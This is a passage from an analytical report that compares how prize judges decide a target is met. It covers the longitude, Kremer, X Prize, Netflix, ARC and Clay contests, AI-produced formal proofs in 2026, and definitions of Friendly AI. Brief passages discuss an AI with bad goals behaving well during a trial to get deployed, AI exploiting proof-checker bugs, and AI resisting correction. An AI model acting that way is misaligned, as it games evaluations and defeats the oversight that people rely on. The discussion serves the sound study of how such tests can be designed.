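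Maskelyne then tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months in 1766 and 1767. He concluded that it could not be relied on to keep the longitude within one degree over a six-week voyage to the West Indies. Harrison published a pamphlet calling the trial unfair. Whoever was right, the only result that contradicted both sea trials came from a judge with a known preference, and no third party could settle the dispute.

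Meanwhile the watchmaker Larcum Kendall finished a copy of H4 in 1769, for £450. The Board held that this didn't satisfy the condition and that Harrison had to make two more watches himself. He made one. King George III had it tested at his private observatory in 1772, where it was wrong by only about a third of a second a day over ten weeks. With the king's support, Harrison petitioned Parliament, which granted him £8,750 in June 1773, when he was 80. The best evidence yet that the design could be copied came two years after this settlement, when James Cook returned from his second voyage around the world full of praise for Kendall's copy, which he had taken with him.

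Harrison received about £23,000 over his lifetime, including advances, which was more than the full prize. But the Board never ruled that he had won it, a fact that lists of past prizes omit. AI Impacts lists the contest as awarded to Harrison and ending in 1735, the year he completed his first sea clock. Diamandis (2009), in *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs*, dates his win to between 1737 and 1764.

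Parliament replaced all earlier longitude Acts in 1774. It halved the top reward to £10,000, asked makers to submit timekeepers in pairs, and required a year of testing at Greenwich as well as trials at sea. These terms stated explicitly much of what the Board had tried to read into "practicable and useful", but nobody won under them.

### Two prizes that nobody disputed

Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, offered a prize in 1959 for human-powered flight. By 1973 he had raised it from £5,000 to £50,000. The pilot had to fly a figure eight around two markers half a mile apart, passing at least ten feet above the ground at the start and the finish. The Royal Aeronautical Society's rules also banned stored energy and lighter-than-air gas, and set a maximum wind speed.

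The figure eight turned out to be a very good choice because it requires a turn in each direction, which tests whether the pilot can control the aircraft as well as keep it in the air. In the early 1960s, two British teams built aircraft that could take off and fly under human power, and one flew more than half a mile in a roughly straight line. A prize for distance might have gone to that aircraft, although it could barely turn. Bryan Allen pedalled Paul MacCready's *Gossamer Condor* around the course in California on August 23, 1977, in about seven and a half minutes. According to Diamandis, MacCready entered to pay off a debt.

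The X Prize Foundation, which Diamandis chaired, announced a $10 million prize for private spaceflight in May 1996. The winner had to fly a privately built craft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres, and repeat the flight in the same craft within two weeks. The repeat flight had a purpose similar to Kremer's second turn. An expendable rocket could have made one flight, but the foundation wanted reusable spacecraft, so it also limited how much of the craft a team could replace between flights. SpaceShipOne, designed by Burt Rutan and paid for by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, reached about 103 kilometres on September 29, 2004, and 112 kilometres five days later.

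The two prizes avoided disputes mainly because neither sponsor had added a word like "useful" to the target. The comfortable margins matter less, since Harrison's watch did three times better than it had to at Barbados and he still faced a dispute. Kremer wanted to see a person fly under their own power, so the measured feat was itself the goal, and a winning aircraft could be useless for every other purpose. The X Prize Foundation also wanted a new industry, but it didn't make the money depend on one. Such a condition would have been a problem for Rutan's team, because SpaceShipOne carried ballast in place of passengers, as the rules allowed, and Virgin Galactic, which licensed the technology, didn't fly its first space tourists until 2023.

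The judges also didn't need to understand the machines. An observer with no knowledge of aerodynamics can see whether an aircraft has rounded a marker, and radar can measure a rocket's altitude without anyone knowing what fuel it burns. Diamandis recommends a finish line so objective that the watching public can tell when somebody has crossed it, and rules that define the problem without prescribing a solution. He had an interest in promoting prizes, but the record of these two prizes supports both recommendations.

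A measurable target also gave teams some protection against a sponsor reluctant to pay. Diamandis admits that the X Prize had no prize money on the day he announced it. The foundation later covered the $10 million with an insurance policy, so the insurer would lose a great deal if a team succeeded. It would therefore look hard for a loophole, and a rule stated in kilometres and days offered very few.

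### A tenth off the error

Netflix's contest shows how much care a purely numerical target can need. Entrants had to predict how many stars, from one to five, particular customers had given particular films. Netflix measured the error of *n* predictions as

√[ (1/*n*) Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² ],

so one large mistake counted for more than several small ones. Its own system scored 0.9525 on the data that would decide the contest. The 10% improvement that would earn $1 million therefore meant reaching 0.8572, a reduction of less than a tenth of a star.

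Entrants in the Netflix Prize could train their systems on about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers. Netflix withheld another 2.8 million ratings, using half for a public leaderboard and half to choose the winner, and did not reveal which were which. It also generally limited teams to one submission a day. A team that adjusted its system to suit the leaderboard would gain little, because different data decided the winner. This was a fairly strong defence against Goodhart's law, at least for the error score itself.

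BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% target on the leaderboard in June 2009, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Several rivals merged into a team called The Ensemble and submitted their final entry on the last day. Both teams scored 0.8567 on the deciding data. The rules awarded a tie to the earlier submission, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had submitted about 20 minutes earlier. That is a poor basis for awarding $1 million after nearly three years of work, but Netflix had published the rule beforehand, and The Ensemble accepted the result.

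Netflix put into service two of the methods behind the entry that won an interim prize in 2007. That entry had blended 107 sets of predictions to improve accuracy by 8.43%. Netflix never used the full winning system, partly because of the engineering work involved and partly because its business had changed. In 2006 it mailed out DVDs, and a customer's rating was among the best available evidence of what to send next. Once people were streaming films, the company could see what they watched and when they stopped watching, so the target, a reasonable proxy when Netflix chose it, had become a poorer one by the time a team met it.

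The contest also put customers' privacy at risk. Netflix had removed names from the ratings, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify some customers by matching the data with public film reviews. After a lawsuit and questions from a US regulator, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010. The error score used to judge entries did not account for privacy.

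### A threshold that fell in its second year

The ARC Prize is closer to this report's subject because its target is a property of an AI system. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and he built a set of puzzles to measure it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right within two attempts. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

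In 2025 ARC Prize offered a grand prize of $700,000 to teams that solved 85% of a private set of puzzles for about $2.50 each. The systems ran without internet access, so entrants couldn't send the puzzles to a commercial model, and winners had to publish their code. The organisers kept the right to award prizes at their "sole discretion" and to give more or fewer in "the spirit of the prize". This clause is surprisingly loose beside such an exact threshold, and a sponsor could use it much as the Board used "practicable and useful".

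The best of that year's 1,455 teams scored 24.03%, at $0.20 a puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Four teams passed 85% in the 2026 results, which came out on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with a freely available model, compressed to run for twelve hours on four graphics cards.

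It is harder to say what the grand prize rewarded in 2026, because the sources disagree. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won it for the score, and Faisal also treats 85% as the score that unlocked it. On the official rules page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize is $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges mark from 0 to 5 on six criteria. Reaching 85% earns only a $150,000 bonus, which goes to the first team to do so, whereas Faisal says all four teams shared it. Another copy of *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, elsewhere on the organisers' website, instead offers $425,000 to the top scorer. These differences don't seem to have caused a dispute, perhaps because Chen had the best score and also did well in the paper contest. If the two contests had had different winners, the organisers might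 have had to explain the discrepancy.

Keeping the puzzles secret gave less protection than the organisers had hoped. It stops a system from memorising the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the correct ARC colours for numbers in the grids, though the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The organisers took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. They believed this exposure was raising scores, but couldn't tell by how much or whether the developers had intended it.

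Test conditions have mattered even more in the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to explore small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a score of 100%, which remains unclaimed because the best eligible entry reached 72.56%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% with software that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the organisers' standard setup, it scored 70.3%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model. A commercial model that needs the internet can't win the prize, but the 30-point gap means that a system has no definite score until somebody specifies the setup.

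ARC Prize's organisers never promised that a score of 85% would mark the arrival of human-like general intelligence. Chollet will consider it to have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. No single contest could establish that, so ARC Prize pays for progress on one set of puzzles and then writes a harder set. It plans to launch a fourth version, aimed at the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027. This is a sensible way to run a prize for capability, because the organisers lose little more than some money and a year's work if an entrant passes a test too early.

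### Filling in the table for Friendly AI

A sixth row for Friendly AI would need a quantity something like how good the system's goals are for people, which nobody has an instrument to measure. Even with such an instrument, the threshold would be hard to set. A watch that was wrong by 60 miles could still win £10,000, because a navigator with a rough position is better off than one with none. An AI with slightly wrong goals is not necessarily better than no AI. In Yudkowsky's car factory example, the AI was wrong only about the colour of the paint, and that was enough for it to resist correction.

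The conditions are a bigger problem. Kremer wanted to know whether a person could fly a certain course, and one flight by the *Condor* settled that, whether or not the aircraft could fly again. A Friendly AI claim covers what a system will do in every situation it meets, including after it has changed itself. A successful trial can't prove such a claim, though one bad act could refute it. The longitude contest had a milder version of this problem. The Board wanted to know whether watches of this kind would work on later voyages and in other hands, which two good voyages by one watch couldn't establish.

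Failure was also easy to see in these contests because the judges had the right answers independently of the entries. Netflix had the actual ratings, and ARC Prize has the solved grids. The Jamaica trial ran into trouble partly because the Board lacked such an answer, so it sent two astronomers across the Atlantic to get one for the next trial. No one can make a similar observation to find out which goals are good for people. Some failures would be obvious anyway, such as an AI attacking its operators. But a capable system with bad goals, unlike Harrison's watch, might perform better during a trial because it predicts that doing so will get it deployed. The trial would then look the same as it would for a friendly system.

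Most of these contests also allowed for many failures. MacCready's team crashed the *Condor* repeatedly, patched it up and flew again, and ARC Prize received 15,154 entries in 2025, all of which fell far short. A sponsor could test an AI safely by giving it little power, but the important claim is about a system with a lot of power. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show the risk of assuming that a result in one setup will hold in another.

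If a trial can't settle the claim, the judge has to examine how the machine works and assess why it should keep working. The Board of Longitude did this in August 1765, when its experts spent about a week having Harrison explain his watch to them. The experts at least knew what a good watch was supposed to do. People sometimes settle claims that cover every possible case, but mainly in mathematics, where they use proofs instead of trials.

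## How mathematicians decide that a problem is solved

Mathematicians state their problems more exactly than people in any other field, but the judge of a prize for solving one still has to decide whether the proof is correct, whether it answers the question the sponsor set, and who deserves the award. In 2026, AI systems helped solve several of the most famous open problems, and computers checked the proofs. The computer checks made correctness much easier to judge, but the other two questions stayed about as hard as before.

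### The rules for a million dollars

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for each of seven problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the current terms, which its board approved in 2018. A solver has to publish the solution, normally in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, and cannot submit it directly to the institute. Other mathematicians then have at least two years to examine it. After that, the institute considers whether the solution has achieved "general acceptance in the global mathematics community", judging by the papers, conferences and awards that discuss or recognise it. If it has, the institute can appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem, and decide after reading their report.

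Other mathematicians therefore do most of the judging, without pay. Some would be delighted to find a mistake in a rival's work, and a mistake in a proof is usually easy to demonstrate once found. The institute can wait, because it loses nothing by paying late and a plausible solution to such a famous problem would be "effectively unmissable".

Each problem has an official description, and only a complete solution to the problem as described can win, not a paper on a closely related question. If a counterexample exploits a special case and the problem remains unsolved after rewording, the institute can pay the author a small sum from other funds and keep the $1 million on offer. This rule is a good idea for any sponsor who doubts their own wording, since it rewards people for exposing a loophole without paying them the full prize.

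The institute promises to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights someone else published earlier. If so, it can mention that person in the citation or include them in the award. If it can't decide who deserves the credit, or whether the proof is correct, it can withhold the prize.

The rules are detailed but give the institute "sole discretion" at almost every step. It keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years, gives no explanation to the people it judges, and hears no appeals. A losing entrant would have little basis for a lawsuit. So far this has hardly mattered, because the institute has made only one award.

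### Poincaré, 2002 to 2010

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked about finite three-dimensional spaces that have no edge. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, must the space be a bent or stretched version of the three-dimensional sphere? In the 1980s Richard Hamilton began developing Ricci flow as a way to answer the question. It evens out the curvature of a space much as heat evens out along a metal bar. But the flow can break down by pinching the space, and Hamilton couldn't control every way this might happen.

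Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, showed how to cut the space at the pinches and let the flow continue. He posted the argument online in three terse papers between November 2002 and July 2003, and never sent them to a journal. Over the next few years, three teams each wrote out the details in hundreds of pages. They found gaps they could fill, but no serious error.

One of these teams, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, presented their account in 2006 as a complete proof and the "crowning achievement" of the theory. Many readers thought they were claiming part of the credit, so checking the proof led to an argument about who had proved it. Cao and Zhu later gave the paper a more modest title.

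The institute awarded Perelman the prize in March 2010, more than seven years after his first paper. Its rules let it accept an alternative to journal publication, and by then experts agreed that the proof was right. Perelman turned down the money that July. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had not given the award to Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. The institute could have included Hamilton under its rules but chose not to.

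### Referees who could not finish

Perelman's readers could follow his argument with enough work, but the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could not fully check it. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales announced his proof in 1998. It combined about 250 pages of argument with three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years they were 99% certain that it was correct, but they had run out of energy to check the remaining calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

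Hales wanted the last 1% of certainty, so he set out to produce a formal proof, which spells out every step in a computer-readable language so that a program called a proof checker can test it against the rules of logic. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the proof took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. His team finished in 2014, and nobody has had a serious reason to doubt the conjecture since. AI has made this kind of work far quicker. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

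With the abc conjecture, by contrast, experts studied the proof and disagreed. The conjecture is, roughly, that when two whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor add up to *c*, *c* is rarely much bigger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof in 2012, in four papers totaling more than 500 pages that relied on a theory he had invented. In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent most of a week discussing it with him. They concluded that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, did not follow and that no small change would repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating distinct objects as identical.

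A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in handling them. Publication changed few minds, and as of 2025 most specialists outside his circle still regarded the conjecture as unproved. By then a Japanese businessman, Nobuo Kawakami, had offered $1 million for a paper showing an inherent flaw in the theory, and Mochizuki had expressed support for translating the theory for a proof checker.

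The abc conjecture, though not a Clay problem, shows why the institute asks for more than publication. A sponsor who paid two years after a refereed journal published the claimed proof would have paid in 2023 for something that most experts rejected. General acceptance is a better test, but it is of little use to a sponsor when the experts split. The few people who had spent years on the theory mostly defended it, while the many doubters had mostly spent much less time on it. Counting the experts on each side can't settle whether a step follows, but a proof checker could if somebody managed to write the step in its language.

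### A proof that nobody has read

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. People claim to have proved it every year, and almost all of them are wrong, so a judge relying on human readers would have the same problem as the judge with 200 claims and a single genuine solution.

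On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, and there was no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers four points:

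1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

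Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement sixteen months before anyone had a proof. Alpöge therefore couldn't have chosen a wording to suit his argument, and nobody could suspect him of it.

The fourth point addressed a newer worry. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unasked, but built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records another set of checks, in which all 175,187 files compile and the main theorems rest only on Lean's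 three standard axioms.

Nobody had read Alpöge's proof, but it took only about a day to establish that it was correct, compared with four years for the first attempt at Kepler. The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, specialists could read it, and another mathematician had been doing so for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it.

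### Whether it is the right theorem

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the one people wanted, which is the difference between verification and validation again. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and the source of the four checks above, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than two. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

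An expert would spot this mistake at once, but longer statements are much harder to inspect. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. This reasoning only works when mathematicians already know which theorem should be true.

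In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a hurried judge who saw Lean code with a paper could easily have assumed so.

This was the main difficulty with quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. They have used it successfully for decades without a rigorous proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. To solve the official Clay problem, someone must prove both that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory exists.

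A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. The physicist David Gross chaired the committee, and one member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-founded the Clay institute and helped to write the official description of the problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) considered the validity of the formal proof the easy part, since a computer checks it, and the hard part deciding "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the object it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

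OpenAI's claim turned out to be right, but a judge who only ran the proof checker would have accepted it on inadequate grounds, because only people who knew the physics could see that something was missing. The first half of the problem also earns no prize money by itself, because the rules require a complete solution, and the mass gap was still open in late November.

The official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem allows several answers. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", with the speed becoming infinite somewhere. The official description, by the American mathematician Charles Fefferman, offers four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In two of them, solutions always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In the other two, some solution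 breaks down, and the solver may apply a smooth outside force.

OpenAI's result of September 8, 2026 was a blow-up with such a force, so it settled the breakdown version, which counts as a complete answer under the official description. But it left open whether a fluid can blow up without a force, so one of the smoothness statements could still have been true. Many people would have considered the unforced case the real question.

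Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University answered it on November 20 with a Lean proof of a blow-up without any force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, correctly calls this a stronger solution than OpenAI's, though the prize description doesn't require the extra strength. To choose between the two, the institute would have to decide whether it promised to pay for the first proof that fits the wording or for the one that best answers the question behind that wording.

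Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but journal referees would judge the written proof, which the computer didn't check.

### Who gets the award

A proof checker can't identify which ideas in a proof are new. In the Navier–Stokes case, Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours after Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge had solved several closely related problems. It also reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) also traces the Alpöge and Buckmaster results to earlier work by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken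 up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using, and OpenAI denied it.

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. The Clay rules provide for awards to persons, and it is unclear whether a company would count as one. A mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted the rule about earlier insights and suggested, not entirely seriously, that the institute might give the prize to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since it can't give one to an AI. The rules would allow them at least a share, which would be better treatment than the institute gave Hamilton.

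OpenAI has avoided forcing a decision by not seeking the prize. Daily Baltic reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, so the prize would have covered at most a tenth of the cost. The publicity was presumably worth more to the company than the prize or the cost, and an award decision could still affect its value.

The Yang–Mills committee accepted OpenAI's theorem but found that the earlier work behind it was "not properly credited". Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI neglected this in its releases. Without that explanation, a sponsor can't tell whether most of the solution was somebody else's work, and may pay the wrong person.

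### Whether people have to understand the proof

On December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute commented on the Riemann proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It accepted that a proof "had been found and formally verified" and called this a moment of enormous historic significance, but it also wrote of an arduous journey still to come, to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". This opens a disagreement about what the prize is for and what its rules require, not about whether the hypothesis is true or the proof correct.

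Part of the delay follows from the rules. The two-year wait begins only with publication, and no journal had published the proof. Even if one had published it that day, the earliest possible award would have been in December 2028. The institute can relax the conditions on publication if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, so a journal article may not be necessary.

The word "understanding" doesn't appear in the 2018 rules, which ask for rigorous examination and general acceptance. In its December statement, the institute refers to "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". For most of the history of mathematics, mathematicians accepted a proof because enough of them had followed it. Now many of them accept the Riemann proof because several proof checkers have passed it, although nobody has followed it yet. One could argue that the proof already has general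 acceptance and only the formalities remain. One could also argue that in 2000 everybody took acceptance to include understanding, so nobody needed to put it in the rules. The institute has the sole right to interpret its rules, and it has chosen the second reading, much as the Board of Longitude read a requirement for copies into "practicable and useful".

The case for requiring understanding rests on why such problems are set. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, argued that a proof either way on Navier–Stokes would not radically change weather forecasting or any other direct application (Tao 2026). The problem was valuable because trying to solve it would produce ideas for the next round of progress, and Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil it for that purpose. The institute similarly describes its aims as deepening human understanding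 of mathematics. On this view, settling the Riemann hypothesis was always a proxy for developing the new mathematics that people expected a proof to need. AI has now settled the hypothesis, but so far it has not given people much of that new mathematics.

The argument on the other side is that the question was whether the zeros lie on the line, and they do. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming the hypothesis, and those results now hold without the assumption, even if nobody can explain why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have also treated Kepler's conjecture as settled since 2014, although the proof is too long for one person to check. Understanding is also a matter of degree. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results of November 20 by how "digested" they are. The first,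 a blow-up for a simpler set of fluid equations, has a proof that people can read. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof has a readable strategy but still needs to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof exists only in Lean. Nobody has said how digested a proof must be to win $1 million, or how many people must understand it.

The two sides mostly disagree about the word "solved". The Riemann hypothesis is solved in the sense that its truth is no longer in question, but a sponsor is still entitled to pay only for a proof that people can learn from. The sponsor should state this condition in advance and say who will decide when a proof has met it. The Clay institute deserves little blame for not foreseeing in 2000, or even in 2018, that mathematicians would accept a proof without understanding it, but a sponsor writing rules today should account for that possibility.

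Understanding mathematical research is also expensive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, have committed $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI-produced research. That is more than twice the Clay prize fund.

### What a Friendly AI prize would inherit

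If somebody stated Friendly AI as a theorem, a proof checker could confirm a proof in a day or so, and most of the work would be deciding whether the theorem was the right one. The Yang–Mills committee could see that OpenAI's first test was too weak because physicists had agreed for decades on what the theory should look like. The Riemann proof was easy to match to its problem because the definitions already existed and people had used them for other purposes. A theorem about Friendly AI would need formal definitions of things like harm and human benefit, and nobody has a tested library of those. A successful proof was good evidence that Axiom's definitions were right because they reproduced a known answer, but there is no known answer for definitions of Friendly AI to reproduce.

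Entrants could also choose the easiest reading of the wording. OpenAI did nothing wrong by proving the version of Navier–Stokes that allowed an outside force, and mathematicians only had to wait ten weeks for the stronger result. If the wording of a Friendly AI prize allowed an equally convenient assumption, such as one about how people will treat the system, the winning AI might be safe only while that assumption held.

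Human understanding would matter more for Friendly AI than it does in mathematics. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, people could safely use it without following the proof, because the statement is short and they know what it means. The people deploying an AI would need to know which assumptions its safety depended on, and whether those assumptions were true of the real world.

The Clay institute's slow pace would also be hard to copy. It took more than seven years to award Perelman the prize, and the delay harmed nobody. A company that believed it had a Friendly AI would be under pressure to deploy it long before the solution had gained general acceptance among mathematicians or anyone else.

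The events of 2026 have also made a badly worded target more dangerous. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky was warning about AI that improves AI, but his point also applies to prizes. A sponsor who publishes a precise test for Friendly AI should now expect AI systems to find a way to pass it, possibly one that the sponsor failed to rule out.

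## Definitions of Friendly AI in words, and what a judge could check

Most published definitions of Friendly AI are about a sentence long. Colleagues can understand from them what a researcher is working on, but a judge with $1 billion to award would have to rely mostly on their own judgment to decide whether a claimed solution qualified.

### Five blanks to fill

A usable definition would fill in the five italicized blanks in this sentence: *this system* will produce *this kind of result*, by *these people's* values, in *these circumstances*, and the judge must be *this sure* of it. The judge will have to fill in any blank the sponsor leaves empty.

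Recent attempts to clarify the word "alignment" have produced similar lists of what its users need to specify. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what they are aligning and to what. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds "for whom", "to what degree" and "by what standard" to the list.

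The definition must specify which system is being judged, because an entrant might submit a trained model, the same model with tools and internet access, or a thousand copies working together. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues on models that Anthropic had trained to follow a written set of principles. Groups of these models met business goals better than single models did, but followed the ethical principles less well. A judge who had certified one model would have learned little about the group. Friendly AI also has to stay friendly as it changes itself, so the definition must cover later versions that nobody can examine yet.

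The sponsor might choose to count the values of the operator, the company that built the system, one country or everyone alive, but somebody still has to decide which of those people's wishes matter. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking tells an AI to order 200 cigarettes. His instruction is clear, but he may intend to give them to a guest. His past choices reveal a preference for cigarettes, though on calm reflection he would probably rather have none in the house. Smoking them would harm his health, and he may value both his health and being left alone to make his own mistakes. If the AI placed the order, a judge could defend ruling that it acted as a Friendly AI should or that it didn't, depending on which of the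 six the definition uses.

Whether an AI counts as aligned can depend on when it is judged. Großmann imagines that an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People would have welcomed the invention. If transformers later caused severe harm, a judge who looked only at consequences could call that AI misaligned decades afterward. Großmann prefers the approach courts take to negligence, judging an action by what people could have known at the time. For a prize, that would mean setting the target before anyone sees the results.

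The last blank needs two numbers. The first is how often the system may fail. Even an AI that fails only once in a million requests fails 100 times a day if it handles 100 million requests daily. The second is how sure the judge must be that the failure rate is within the limit.

The table shows how far five well-known definitions fill the blanks.

| Definition | Which system | Whose values | Good result | Circumstances | How sure |
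|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that benefit people | Any AI able to make real-world plans | Humans in general | Benefit without harm | Any job people give it | Less risk than from an uploaded human mind |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI that works out people's deeper wishes | Humankind | What people would agree on if they knew more and thought longer | All, with more caution where the answer is unclear | Blank |
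| Stable, desirable utility function | An AI that has a utility function | Blank | Whatever "desirable" means | After any change to itself | Blank |
| Intent alignment | An AI with an operator | The operator | The AI tries to do what the operator wants | Blank | Blank |
| Corrigibility | An AI with people responsible for it | Those people | The AI accepts correction and shutdown | Whenever they ask | Blank |

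Only one row has anything in the last column, and it is a comparison with a technology that doesn't exist.

### Actions that benefit people

Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions", looks the easiest to check, because a judge can count deaths, injuries and money lost. It also works for some disagreements. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a friendly traffic controller could find out and direct cars to that side, and a judge could look up the accident figures.

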